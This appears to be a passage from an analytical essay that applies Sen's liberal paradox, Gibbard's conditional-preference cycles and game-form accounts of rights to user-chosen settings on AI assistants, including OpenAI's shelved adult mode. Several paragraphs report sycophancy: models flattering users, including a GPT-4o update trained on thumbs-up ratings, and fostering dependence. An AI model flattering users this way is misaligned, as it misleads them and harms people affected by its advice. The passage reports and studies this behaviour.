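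Free choice is therefore *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no available state is better for some users and worse for none. Every user gets a state that they rank first or joint first. If Ann and Ben cared only about their own switches, Ann's joint favorites would be (off, off) and (off, on), and Ben's would be (off, on) and (on, on). Only (off, on) is on both lists, and they get it by choosing for themselves.

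When users care only about their own assistants, banning a setting that someone uses makes that user worse off and nobody better off. Personalization is also a Pareto improvement for these users, as Gârbacea describes it, as long as they can still choose the behavior everyone had before and at least one of them prefers another option.

The users in this proof need not be selfish. Ann may care a great deal about Ben, as long as this gives her no reason to rank one of his settings above another. The proof also uses preferences as they are at the time of choosing, so someone who picks a flattering assistant and later regrets it still got the state they had ranked first.

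### A market model that assumes such users

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) reach an encouraging result about personalization for users who care only about their own assistants. They study a game in which several companies offer AI models, and each company wants users to act in ways that suit it. A drug maker, for example, might offer doctors a diagnostic model that favors its own products. Each company first commits to a way of conversing. Each user then picks a company's model, talks to it and takes an action. A company can commit to a different way of conversing with each user in the personalized version of the game, but has to use the same one for everybody in the anonymous version.

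User i's payoff has the form

uᵢ(aᵢ, y),

where aᵢ is the user's own action and y is the state of the world, such as which illness a patient has. No other user's action appears in it. A company's payoff, by contrast, depends on what all the users do. Only the companies can care about other people's choices, so Sen's conflict between users cannot arise.

The main theorem concerns *Nash equilibria*, situations in which no company can gain by changing only its own behavior. It assumes that each company's payoff is a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's payoff is a weighted sum of the companies' parts for that user, with no negative weights. If these conditions hold exactly, every user in the personalized game does at least as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has only the information all the companies share. If the conditions hold approximately,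 the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors.

To see why, suppose that some user did worse than this. Any company could offer that user the ideal conversation, and the user would accept. The user's payoff would rise, and since it is a weighted sum of the companies' payoffs from that user, at least one company's payoff from that user would rise too. No other user's action would change, so that company's payoff from the other users would stay the same. The company would therefore gain by making the offer, which means the original situation was not an equilibrium.

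The anonymous game can turn out much worse for users than personalization. Suppose that two companies know a number between 1 and 10 and two users do not. A user gets 0.9 for naming the number and 0.1 for declining to guess. A random guess yields only 0.09 on average, so a user who doesn't know the number declines. Company 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 names the number and 2/3 if user 2 declines, and company 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. If both companies keep quiet, both users decline and each company gets 2/3. A company that revealed the number would inform both users and get only 1/3, so both companies keep quiet and each user gets 0.1. With personalization, company 1 could tell only user 1 and company 2 only user 2, and both users would get 0.9.

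This is a good argument for letting models treat users differently, but it shows only that users are protected from companies, not from one another. To describe Ann and Ben, the formal model would have to make Ann's payoff depend on what Ben does. A company that won Ben over with better erotica would then make Ann worse off, and the theorem puts no limit on her loss. Collina and colleagues also tested their conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies, and those for the personalized game held approximately. The test compared the companies' interests with the users' but did not measure whether users mind what other people's models do.

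### How much meddling causes a cycle

People can have some meddlesome preferences without causing a cycle. Julian Blau showed in *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975) that with two people, Sen's conflict arises only if each opposes the other's choice more strongly than they care about their own. Blau called only such people meddlesome, a narrower use of the word than the one here.

Rankings allow some comparisons of strength, even though they assign no points. In Ann's original ranking, her preference about her own switch spans first place, (off, off), to second, (on, off). Her objection to Ben's switch spans first place to third, (off, on). The second span contains the first, so her objection to Ben's switch is stronger than her preference about her own. The same is true of Ben, counting from the bottom of his ranking.

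Now reverse the weights, so that Ann loses two points if her own switch is on and one if Ben's is, and Ben gains two points if his own switch is on and one if Ann's is:

- Ann: (off, off), (off, on), (on, off), (on, on)
- Ben: (on, on), (off, on), (on, off), (off, off)

Each user still has a preference about the other's switch. If both choose for themselves, the result is (off, on), which both rank second. No other state is better for both, so free choice is efficient again.

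Saari and Petron, in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, extend this kind of comparison to larger groups. They say a person's choice of x over y creates a *strong negative externality* for anyone who ranks y above x with at least one other state between them. They propose making people decisive only when their choice has no such effect, and say this removes every cycle.

They derive this condition by explaining where the cycles come from. Suppose Ann and Ben both had the same circular preferences: (off, off) over (on, off), (on, off) over (off, on), and (off, on) over (off, off). The Pareto principle alone would then produce the cycle. Now make Ann decisive over the first pair and Ben over the last. Ben's view of the first pair and Ann's view of the last no longer matter, so both can be reversed without changing the outcome. Reversing them makes both people's preferences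 consistent and gives Ann's and Ben's original rankings of the three states. Sen's condition thus makes a procedure treat people with consistent preferences as it would treat people with circular ones. Counting the states that a person ranks between the two in a pair recovers some of the lost information.

Saari and Petron also state that in every cycle, each individual suffers at least one strong negative externality, and they describe the cycles as a sign of a dysfunctional society. The claim about externalities is true of Ann and Ben but not of every bystander. A third user, Cal, could be an exception. Cal's own switch stays fixed, and Cal ranks (on, off) first, (off, off) second and (off, on) third. Cal agrees with the others that (on, off) is better than (off, on), so the cycle remains. Cal disagrees with both Ann's choice and Ben's, but each choice is between two states that are next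 to each other in Cal's ranking, so neither imposes a strong negative externality on Cal.

Their claim that the condition removes every cycle has an exception too. Suppose that three people are each decisive over one pair from the same three states:

- Person 1 ranks the states x, z, y and decides between x and y.
- Person 2 ranks them y, x, z and decides between y and z.
- Person 3 ranks them z, y, x and decides between z and x.

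Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, although nobody objects strongly to any of the three choices.

Personal settings cannot produce this exception. Suppose there are no ties and nobody objects strongly to any step in a cycle. Suppose also that we follow the cycle from the state that any one person ranks lowest, going from each state to the one it beats. The person ranks the second state above the first, but only one place above, because they have no strong objection. Each further step also moves up one place in their ranking, until they agree with a step, which leads to a state they rank lower. The states already passed fill every lower place, so that step must return to the start. Each person therefore agrees with exactly one step.

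If one step came from the Pareto principle, everyone would agree with it, including whoever decided another step. That person would also agree with the step they decided. Without a Pareto step, every step would be a user changing their own settings. Any user who changed a setting would have to change it back before the cycle closed, and would agree with both changes. Either way, somebody would agree with two steps, which is impossible. So Saari and Petron's condition does work for personal settings.

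The condition works, but with Ann's and Ben's original rankings it takes away every choice that either could make about their own switch, because each such choice creates a strong negative externality for the other. Only the Pareto principle remains, and it rules out only (off, on), the state that free choice would have produced. Sen's reply to Hillinger and Lapham applies here with little change, since a liberty protects very little if it gives way whenever somebody strongly objects.

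The condition also depends on how much detail the states include. Suppose the milder Ann, who loses only one point if Ben's switch is on, also has a setting for emoji, where the wrong choice loses her half a point. In her ranking, the state with Ben's switch off and the wrong emoji now comes between the states with his switch off and on. Her objection to Ben's choice becomes strong because of her slight preference about emoji. Saari and Petron mention using measured intensities instead, which would avoid this but require comparing how much different people care.

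Relying on other people's indifference also makes freedom insecure, because it lasts only while they remain indifferent. Christian List (2004) made this point in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Republican?*, which discusses the republican theory of freedom defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit. On that theory, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. List argued that republicans therefore cannot easily escape Sen's paradox by assuming that people have no meddlesome preferences.

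Saari and Petron's condition has a weakness: Ben can lose his switch because Ann comes to object more strongly to his choice, even if his own wishes and behavior stay the same. If a company gives Ben the switch outright, his control is secure, and Ann's indifference affects only whether the outcome is efficient.

### Disapproval, harm and spillover

A ranking shows that Ann wants Ben's switch off, but not why. She may disapprove of what he reads, or she may expect it to make him treat other people badly. His choices may also change how her own assistant behaves. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) treats the first two reasons differently because it separates interests from preferences. It holds that people may do as they please, however much others dislike it, so long as they do not damage the interests of others.

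Ann could object to Ben's stories without having any contact with him, reading a story, or meeting anyone the stories affected. Saari and Petron compare their condition to noise laws, which authorities enforce only if a neighbor cares enough to complain. But unlike a neighbor who hears loud music, Ann isn't exposed to anything Ben's assistant writes unless he shows it to her.

Settings that look entirely private can harm third parties. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss people who ask assistants for advice about their relationships and hard decisions. They cite evidence that *sycophantic* models, which agree with users without good reason, make users more dependent and less inclined to act for the benefit of others. If someone sets an assistant to take their side and then asks it about a quarrel with their sister, the advice may hurt her too. According to Anderson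 and colleagues, companies mostly optimize for each user's satisfaction and treat effects on everyone else as something to audit afterward.

They propose that companies offer at least one mode designed for long-term well-being, with added constraints on harm to others. Users would have to opt in, which makes the mode a personal setting. That seems a reasonable way to protect users from their own short-term wishes, but it protects the sister less, because the people most attached to an assistant that always agrees may be the least likely to switch.

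Spillover through training affects even users who care only about their own assistant. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The update changed the assistant even for people who had never rated anything, though users who approved a pleasant answer were not choosing flattery for strangers. Anderson and colleagues take such withdrawals as a sign that flattery is a predictable result of training on approval.

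The efficiency proof can fail even when no user disapproves of another's settings. Suppose three users can each choose a flattering setting, and the company trains the shared model on the resulting conversations. Each user who chooses flattery gains two points, but all three users lose one point because the training makes the model less reliable. Choosing flattery therefore gives a user a net gain of one point, whatever the others do. If all three choose it, each ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, whereas each would have 0 if none did. The users care only about their own conversations, and their rankings depend on one another's settings only because the company trains the shared model on those conversations. If it stopped doing so, each user's choice would again affect only that user.

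These distinctions also make opinion polls hard to interpret. Someone who tells a pollster that chatbots should not write sexual fiction may disapprove of it, may worry about children, or may be thinking only of their own chatbot. Even clear disapproval would not be enough to produce Sen's cycle. A pollster would have to ask whether people would accept a setting they dislike on their own assistant to stop another user from having a setting that user likes.

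### Sexual content for adults

Sexual fiction is the closest real case to Sen's example, and OpenAI nearly offered Ben's switch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, with release expected that December. *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026* (Divya, 2025) reported that the mode would probably be off by default and that paying subscribers could opt in. The mode would then have been a personal setting, though common rules would have restricted it to adults. According to Telepolis' *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona*, OpenAI planned to start with text and leave out images, video and voice.

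In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the release to work on other features. The company said that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reported. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely after pushback from staff, investors and advisors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides. In September 2026 ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and there was no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

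People objected to adult mode for several reasons. In January 2026, according to Telepolis, OpenAI's own advisory council warned that users might form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. That concern is about harm to Ben himself. It may justify a warning or a delay, but it is not evidence that his choice affects anyone else.

The council also worried that minors would get access. At one point OpenAI's age check was wrong in about 12% of cases, and Telepolis puts the number of weekly users under 18 at up to 100 million. At that error rate, millions of teenagers might have been able to use the mode. This harm would come from OpenAI's decision to offer a switch while its age check was so unreliable, whether or not Ben, an adult, turned his on. A better check would reduce the harm and leave Ben's choice as it was.

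Images of real people are a clearer case of harm to third parties. Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, points to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which users had "digitally undress" people in photos. Many of the pictures showed real women who had not consented. Two states that differ in whether a user can make such a picture also differ in what happens to the woman in it, so the user has no private claim to decide between them. This objection does not apply to invented characters in a story that only Ben reads.

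Disapproval can still influence a company's decision when no one alleges harm. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) mentions concern about risks to OpenAI's reputation as well as to society. If enough people think badly of a company because of what its adult users read in private, their disapproval becomes a business cost. Investors who have no view about erotica may then want the product stopped.

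But none of this amounts to Sen's cycle, which requires people who, like Ann and Ben, care more about each other's setting than about their own. The reported critics of adult mode wanted OpenAI not to release it, so their dispute with the users who wanted it was about the common rules. Because the two groups disagreed, the Pareto principle favored neither side.

### Which preferences should count

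In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen proposed resolving the conflict by keeping the liberties intact and restricting the Pareto principle. A person can have a preference without wanting it to count in a collective decision. The restricted principle applies only when everyone has the same preference and everyone wants it to count.

Someone who respects other people's spheres will withhold some preferences from this test. Ann wants her own switch off, and Ben wants his on. These preferences fit together in a consistent ranking, with (off, on) first, (on, off) last and the other two states in between, in either order. If Ann respects Ben's sphere, she wants a preference of hers to count only if it also fits into such a ranking. Her ranking of the four states contains six comparisons, and three of them fit: the two about her own switch, and her preference for (off, off) over (on, on).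 She withholds the other three, including her preference for (on, off) over (off, on), the only comparison on which she and Ben agree.

Once Ann withholds it, the restricted principle no longer rules out (off, on). Neither user's liberty rules it out either, so the rule can select (off, on), which is what Ann and Ben would choose for themselves. Ben doesn't have to withhold anything. The result would be the same if Ben respected Ann's sphere and Ann insisted on having all her preferences counted.

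One respectful person is enough in larger groups too. A shared preference counts only if that person wants it to, so every shared preference that counts fits the same ranking as the protected choices. Everything that can rule out a state therefore follows one consistent ranking, which cannot contain a cycle. The argument requires that the protected choices not form a cycle among themselves, and Ann's and Ben's do not.

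Sen's proposal is gentler than a ban on meddlesome preferences, because Ann decides for herself which preferences to withhold. But it is also less secure, because if neither she nor Ben is willing to withhold any, the restricted principle is the same as the original one and the conflict returns. List's objection therefore still applies, although Ben's liberty now depends on somebody's respect for it instead of on everybody's indifference.

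A company could avoid this uncertainty by ignoring all preferences about other people's settings, whether or not the people who hold them agree to this. It would then ignore sincere moral views along with idle curiosity. Ann may have thought hard about sexual fiction and concluded that it degrades its readers. If the company treats her view as nosiness, it has already assumed that Ben's reading is nobody else's business, which may be what she disputes.

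The objection is serious, but it does less damage to Sen's own version. Ann keeps her conviction, and she can still try to persuade Ben or campaign for a different common rule. She only stops using her conviction, together with Ben's quite different reasons, to override what each of them would choose alone. She can do this without thinking she is wrong about the fiction, if she thinks the decision is Ben's.

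Preferences based on harm are harder to handle. Suppose Ann wants Ben's switch off because she expects the stories to make him dangerous to other people. Her ranking is the same as before, so Sen's test withholds the same three comparisons. The test takes the protected spheres as given, so the company has to consider evidence of harm earlier, when it decides whether Ben should have the switch.

Withholding a preference also does not remove it. After Ann respectfully withholds hers and the rule selects (off, on), she and Ben would both still prefer (on, off).

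## Personal settings as options in a game

One step in Ann and Ben's cycle relies on the Pareto principle. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that liberties can conflict even without that principle if people have *conditional preferences*. Users of an assistant have such preferences when the setting they want for themselves depends on what other users choose.

### A cycle made of liberties alone

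Suppose that Ruth and Omar work together, and each can choose whether their own assistant writes in a formal or a casual style. Ruth wants her documents to match Omar's, while Omar wants his to look different from hers. With Ruth's style written first, they rank the four states from best to worst as follows:

- Ruth: (formal, formal), (casual, casual), (casual, formal), (formal, casual)
- Omar: (casual, formal), (formal, casual), (formal, formal), (casual, casual)

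Minimal liberty would make each person decisive over a single pair of states, while Gibbard's condition makes each person decisive over every pair that differs only in that person's own affairs. It is hard to accept the first condition and reject the second. As Suzumura (2007) argues in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, if people may paint their bedroom walls pink when everyone else's are yellow, they should be just as free to do so when everyone else's are blue.

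But if Ruth and Omar are both decisive over their own style in this full sense, every state loses to another:

| State | Loses to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (formal, formal) | (formal, casual) | Omar wants to differ |
| (formal, casual) | (casual, casual) | Ruth wants to match |
| (casual, casual) | (casual, formal) | Omar wants to differ |
| (casual, formal) | (formal, formal) | Ruth wants to match |

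Nothing in the table depends on the Pareto principle, so Sen's proposal to restrict that principle cannot help here.

Suzumura traces the problem to how the protected pairs fit together. From any state, changing Omar's style, then Ruth's, then Omar's back, then Ruth's back forms a loop. Each step is between two states over which either Omar or Ruth is decisive. A rule for collective choice can respect a set of liberties for all possible preferences only if the liberties contain no loop of this kind. Ann's and Ben's switches form the same loop, but their preferences never favor every step around it, because Ann wants her switch off and Ben wants his on, whatever the other does.

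Gibbard also considered a weaker condition, which protects a person's preference about their own affairs only if it is unconditional. Ann's and Ben's preferences about their own switches pass this test. Ruth's and Omar's do not, so neither of them can rule anything out and their cycle disappears. But the weaker condition still conflicts with the Pareto principle. Gibbard's example involved two people who each choose white or yellow bedroom walls, and their rankings have exactly the pattern of Ann's and Ben's. (He responded by letting people waive their rights.)

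The weaker condition also seems to protect too little. Just because Ruth cares about matching a colleague, a company could choose her writing style for her without violating the condition. Most people would still say the style was hers to choose.

### Rights as permitted options

The philosopher Robert Nozick understood rights differently. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people exercise their rights by fixing some features of the world, and that any collective choice is limited to what they leave open. One of his examples was his own choice between living in Massachusetts and New York. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, call this the procedural approach. It describes rights by the actions the rules permit and the outcomes those actions lead to, without mentioning anyone's preferences.

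Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed this idea in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), which Suzumura's collection reprints. They borrowed an example from Gibbard in which a conformist and a nonconformist each choose between a white and a blue shirt. If white stands for formal and blue for casual, the conformist has Ruth's ranking and the nonconformist has Omar's.

Suppose Ruth and Omar choose at the same time, and neither knows what the other wants or will do. Each might play safe by avoiding their worst case. If Ruth chooses formal, she risks (formal, casual), her last choice. If she chooses casual, the worst she can get is (casual, formal), her third choice, so she chooses casual. If Omar chooses casual, he risks (casual, casual), his last choice. If he chooses formal, the worst he can get is his third choice, so he chooses formal.

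The result is (casual, formal). Ruth would have preferred (formal, formal), which was available and differs only in her own style. If she is decisive over these two states, the outcome violates Sen's condition. Yet nobody coerced her or took away any of her options. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura conclude that her right to choose consists of her freedom to pick either style, and that any outcome of such free choices respects that right. Whichever pair Sen's condition protects, there are rankings under which cautious free choices violate the condition.

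Their account also explains why Gibbard's cycle arises. Ruth can rule out both states in which she writes formally by choosing casual, and both states in which she writes casually by choosing formal. But no choice of her own style can rule out both states in which she and Omar differ. If she is decisive over both of her protected pairs, her preferences rule out those two states, which gives her the power to match Omar whatever he does. Omar's preferences likewise give him the power to differ from Ruth. They cannot both have these powers, and neither power is part of an ordinary right to choose a style.

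A referee of the article objected that some people might claim a right to conform or a right to be different. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura replied that someone who claims a right to be different normally wants freedom from punishment for it, not a guarantee that nobody else will wear the same shirt. The same seems true of assistants. A company can promise Omar a choice of styles, but it could promise him a unique style only by controlling everyone else's choices.

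### What rankings leave out

In *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006), Pattanaik and Xu make a related point about rules for collective choice in general. Suppose Ruth and Omar keep the same rankings but are now optimists, each aiming for their favorite state. Ruth chooses formal in the hope of (formal, formal), and Omar chooses formal in the hope of (casual, formal). The result is (formal, formal) instead of the earlier (casual, formal), although neither the rankings nor the available states have changed. A rule that takes only rankings and available states as inputs must give the same result in both situations, even though people who choose freely may well reach different states depending on how cautious they are.

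The order of choice also matters. If Ruth chooses first and Omar can see her choice, he will make his style different, so she chooses casual and the result is (casual, formal). If Omar chooses first, Ruth will match him, so he chooses formal and the result is (formal, formal). Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, points out that whoever chooses second can decide whether the two shirts match, a power that an equal right to choose one's own shirt does not include. A company that wanted to give Ruth and Omar only equal control over their own styles would therefore have to avoid fixing an order in which the later user can respond and the earlier one cannot.

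Sen's condition causes no trouble if only two states are available and people know it. Suppose that Omar's assistant can write only formally. Ruth then chooses between (formal, formal) and (casual, formal), and she takes the first. Pattanaik and Xu conclude that the difficulty comes from extending her power over these two states to every longer list of available states that contains them. Sen's proof needs this extension, and Geist described dropping it as cheating. But Ruth's case gives a good reason to drop it, since choosing her style does not let her choose between two complete states when Omar's style is still undecided.

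Even the narrower power depends on Ruth knowing what is available. If she wrongly believed that Omar could choose a casual style, she might choose casual herself as a precaution. Her free choice would then give her the worse of the two available states.

### A settings menu as a game form

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura represent rights with a *game form*, which lists each person's options and the outcome of each combination of options, but not people's preferences. Adding preferences turns the game form into a game. A settings menu fits this description well. The users are the players, the permitted settings are their options, and if the users choose s1, ..., sn, the outcome is (c; s1, ..., sn). The company can write the menu without knowing the users' preferences.

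Game forms can also represent rights that depend on what someone else does first. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura give the example of a guest who may attend a party only if the host has invited them. Users often depend on developers in a similar way. They may choose a casual style only if the developer offers it in the application, so a user who finds no such option has not lost a right to it.

Other rights protect people without giving them anything to choose. The state must not arrest people without a proper warrant, even if some of them would like to be arrested. Sen's condition does not easily represent such a right because the condition ties the outcome to the right-holder's preferences. A game form can represent the right as a limit on what the state may do. Ann's claim that a model should not give out her home address can work the same way, by removing an option from everyone else.

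But a list of permitted actions leaves out motives. Pattanaik and Xu consider an employer who may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not for the worker's religion. A game form can only permit or prohibit dismissal as a whole, so it either allows dismissal for religion or also rules out dismissal for acceptable reasons. The same problem would arise if Ruth's manager gave her worse assignments because of the style she had chosen. She would have the same options but less freedom to use them.

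Describing something as a game form also doesn't make it liberal. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura note that a feud between two mafia families has players, strategies and outcomes too. McQuillin and Sugden similarly treat an action as legitimate if it follows the rules, without assuming that the rules are justified. Users who can choose freely from a menu of settings therefore have all the rights that the menu defines, even if the options are very poor.

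### Ann and Ben's game

Ann and Ben's two switches form a game form with four outcomes. In the table below, 4 stands for a user's favorite outcome and 1 for their least favorite. Ann's number comes first. The numbers show only the order of each user's preferences, so Ann's 3 and Ben's 3 may represent different amounts of satisfaction.

| | Ben's switch off | Ben's switch on |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's switch off** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
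| **Ann's switch on** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

Ann gets one more point with her switch off and Ben gets one more with his on, whatever the other does. If they choose freely, they therefore end up at (off, on), which gives each 2 points, while (on, off) would give each 3.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, so both confess, though both would be better off if neither did. Saari and Petron credit Fine with noticing in 1975 that Sen's book example has the same structure. Unlike Ruth and Omar, Ann and Ben need no information about each other, and it makes no difference whether they are cautious or optimistic or who chooses first.

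The game form removes the contradiction because two people with two switches always produce some outcome, whereas Sen's three requirements left no state to select. On Nozick's view, the Pareto principle could apply only to what their choices leave open. Once Ann has chosen off and Ben has chosen on, only (off, on) remains, with nothing to compare it to. But this doesn't make (off, on) efficient. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura set aside the conflict with the Pareto principle in their article, but say they believe it persists under virtually every plausible concept of individual rights.

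Sen's formulation is closely related to the game. Suppose that every combination of settings is available and that each user is decisive over any two states that differ only in that user's setting. These liberties rule out a state exactly when some user would prefer to change their own setting while everyone else's stays the same. The remaining states are therefore the game's Nash equilibria. For Ann and Ben, the only equilibrium is (off, on), and it is inefficient. Ruth and Omar's game has no equilibrium if each must pick one style rather than choose at random.

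This suggests a limit to the shirt example. People usually choose a shirt for the day, but Ruth can change her settings as soon as she sees one of Omar's documents. If they start at (casual, formal), she will switch to formal, he will then switch to casual, and she will switch to casual too. They could keep going around Gibbard's cycle until one of them gave up. Sen's condition correctly identifies (casual, formal) as a state Ruth would want to leave, even though she arrived there freely.

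Peleg proves that any other game form that gives Ruth and Omar the same powers will also have no equilibrium, so their problem does not come from the details of the menu. He doesn't regard this as a paradox, because game theory allows people to choose at random. If each place in a ranking were worth one point, there would be an equilibrium in which Ruth chose formal with probability three quarters and Omar chose it with probability one half. Few people would set a writing style at random. Peleg also suggests that a society can change its rules, which is perhaps more practical but could mean taking the choice away from Ruth or Omar.

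### Inefficiency in other menus

Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, studied Sen's problem for game forms in general. They distinguished several senses in which rights can be inconsistent with the Pareto principle, and gave conditions on the game form under which the inconsistency arises for different kinds of equilibrium. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, cite this work as proof that several natural variants of Sen's theorem still hold when rights are modeled as game forms.

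Peleg derives one such variant from their results. A person can *veto* an outcome if they have an option that prevents it whatever everyone else does. If two people can each veto the same outcome, then for some preferences the game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available outcome.

To prove this, let x be an outcome that Ann and Ben can each veto, and suppose that everyone likes x best and is indifferent between all the other outcomes. Let Ann and Ben both choose options that veto x. If either of them changes their choice, the other's veto still prevents x, and nobody else can bring x about. No one can gain by acting alone, so this is an equilibrium, although everyone would prefer x.

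A settings menu easily meets the condition. If two users have at least two settings each, both can veto any state by choosing a different setting from the one they have in that state. For example, Ann can veto (on, off) by leaving her switch off, and Ben can veto it by turning his on.

This result is weaker than Sen's theorem in one respect. In the proof everybody wants the same outcome, so the inefficient equilibrium is a failure of coordination. Ann and Ben could escape it by agreeing to change their switches together, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement. In their original game, each would be tempted to change back after making such an agreement.

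But the pattern of the original game can also arise in any menu that gives two users at least two settings each. Call two of each user's settings off and on. Suppose that, whatever anyone else does, the first user wants their own switch off and the second wants theirs on, and both like any further settings of their own even less. As with Ann and Ben, each also cares more about the other's switch than about their own. Suppose too that all the other users prefer the first switch on and the second off to the reverse. Free choice will then produce (off, on), but everyone would prefer (on, off) with all other settings unchanged. Adding more options or users cannot rule this out.

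Some game forms avoid the problem. Peleg calls a game form acceptable if it has at least one equilibrium for every combination of preferences and all its equilibria are efficient. His result on vetoes implies that no two people in such a game form can veto the same outcome, so a menu that lets two users choose their own settings cannot be acceptable in this sense. Suzumura and Yoshihara identify conditions under which a society can choose a game form that is both liberal and efficient, but if that game form is efficient for all preferences, its liberties cannot include this kind of control for two people.

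### Sen's defense of decisiveness

Sen defended his approach in *Minimal Liberty* (1992). Pattanaik and Xu explain that he restated it there in terms of what a society chooses. In this version, a person has a right only if there are at least two states over which they are decisive. Sen treated this condition as necessary but not sufficient, so he did not have to show that it captures everything people mean by a right. That answers critics who say decisiveness leaves something out, but not the shirt example, in which people seem to have a right even though the condition fails.

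Sen also questioned how much game forms add. In a passage that Suzumura and Yoshihara quote, he warned that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'". For Sen, the relation between the two approaches depends on how a society decides which options to permit, and therefore on what a game form contains and why.

Suppose that Ben could also have his assistant add sexual fiction to the documents that Ann's assistant summarizes for her. A game form can include this option as easily as omit it. The reason to omit it is that, with it, Ann could receive sexual fiction even when her own switch is off. Explaining what is wrong with the option therefore requires looking at the outcome for Ann, which is what Sen's condition was about.

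Sen had already argued in the 1980s that rights involve more than direct control. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura discuss the example of a Hindu who has a right to be cremated according to Hindu rites. After death this person can no longer choose, but others can still respect or violate the right. The three accept Sen's point and propose broadening their account so that someone else may act as the right-holder would have chosen.

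The same question arises when an assistant infers a user's preferences. If Omar's assistant correctly infers that he wants short answers, he gets the outcome he would have chosen, but he hasn't chosen it himself. This satisfies decisiveness, which requires only that the outcome follow his preference. On the broadened game-form account, his right is also intact if the assistant acts on his behalf. But Sen recognized that how an outcome comes about can matter. A person who would always choose vegetarian food loses something if other people serve it without offering a choice. Likewise, Omar may be content with short answers and still want a setting he can change.

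## Whether users could trade or give up their settings

Free choice leaves Ann and Ben at (off, on), although both prefer (on, off). Ann could agree to turn her switch on if Ben turns his off. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends such deals and quotes others who do. Brian Barry held that a private sphere protects people against unwanted interference, not against trading with others, and Russell Hardin counted exchange and contract among the most important liberal rights. On this view, Sen is the illiberal one, because he protects Ann's control of her switch even when she would rather bargain it away. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a historical review, finds that critics from Hillinger and Lapham in 1971 to the economists James Buchanan and Dennis Mueller in 1996 reached the same conclusion.

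### Gibbard's rule for waiving a right

Gibbard turned this idea into a rule for collective choice in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). The rule does not model the negotiation. It works out from everyone's rankings whether a person would do better not to insist on a right. Suppose that Ann prefers x to y and the two states differ only in her own setting. The rule tests her right to x over y as follows:

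1. Suppose that Ann uses the right, which moves the outcome from y to x.
2. Find every state that could follow from x, in one move or several. Each move must either be one that everybody prefers or one in which another user changes their own setting to suit themselves.
3. If any of these states, other than y itself, is no better for Ann than y, she waives the right. Otherwise she keeps it, and it rules out y whenever x is available.

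Ann and Ben each have two rights to test:

| Right | What could follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's, to (off, off) over (on, off) | Ben turns his switch on, and Ann likes (off, on) less than (on, off) | Waived |
| Ann's, to (off, on) over (on, on) | Nothing as bad for her as (on, on), her last choice | Kept |
| Ben's, to (on, on) over (on, off) | Ann turns her switch off, and Ben likes (off, on) less than (on, off) | Waived |
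| Ben's, to (off, on) over (off, off) | Nothing as bad for him as (off, off), his last choice | Kept |

The two rights the users keep rule out (on, on) and (off, off), and the Pareto principle rules out (off, on). That leaves (on, off), the state they would have bargained for.

Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind can satisfy the Pareto principle for every combination of rankings. One way to see why is to suppose that the remaining claims form a cycle, and to follow it from each state to the one that beats it, without visiting any state twice. Unanimous preferences alone cannot form a cycle, so at some point a user, say Ann, leaves a state y by changing her own setting. She kept her right to do this, so every state between this change and her next one must be better for her than y, unless it is y itself. If she acted more than once, each state she left would be better for her than the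 one she left before, so the cycle could never return to y. She therefore acts only once, and y is the worst state in the cycle for her.

The step into y cannot have been unanimous, because Ann preferred the state before it. Another user must have taken that step by changing their own setting, and the same argument applies to that user, and so on around the cycle. So the supposed cycle consists only of users changing their own settings, exactly once each. Since nobody changes a setting back, the steps never return to the starting state. There can therefore be no cycle, so at least one state always survives.

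Gibbard's rule gives users a weaker kind of liberty. Ann is no longer decisive over (off, off) and (on, off) in Sen's sense, because the rule chooses the one she ranks lower. The rule also doesn't require her agreement. A company could follow it by working out her ranking and turning on sexual fiction on her behalf, but she could reasonably object that she had never made a deal.

### Bluffs and corrections

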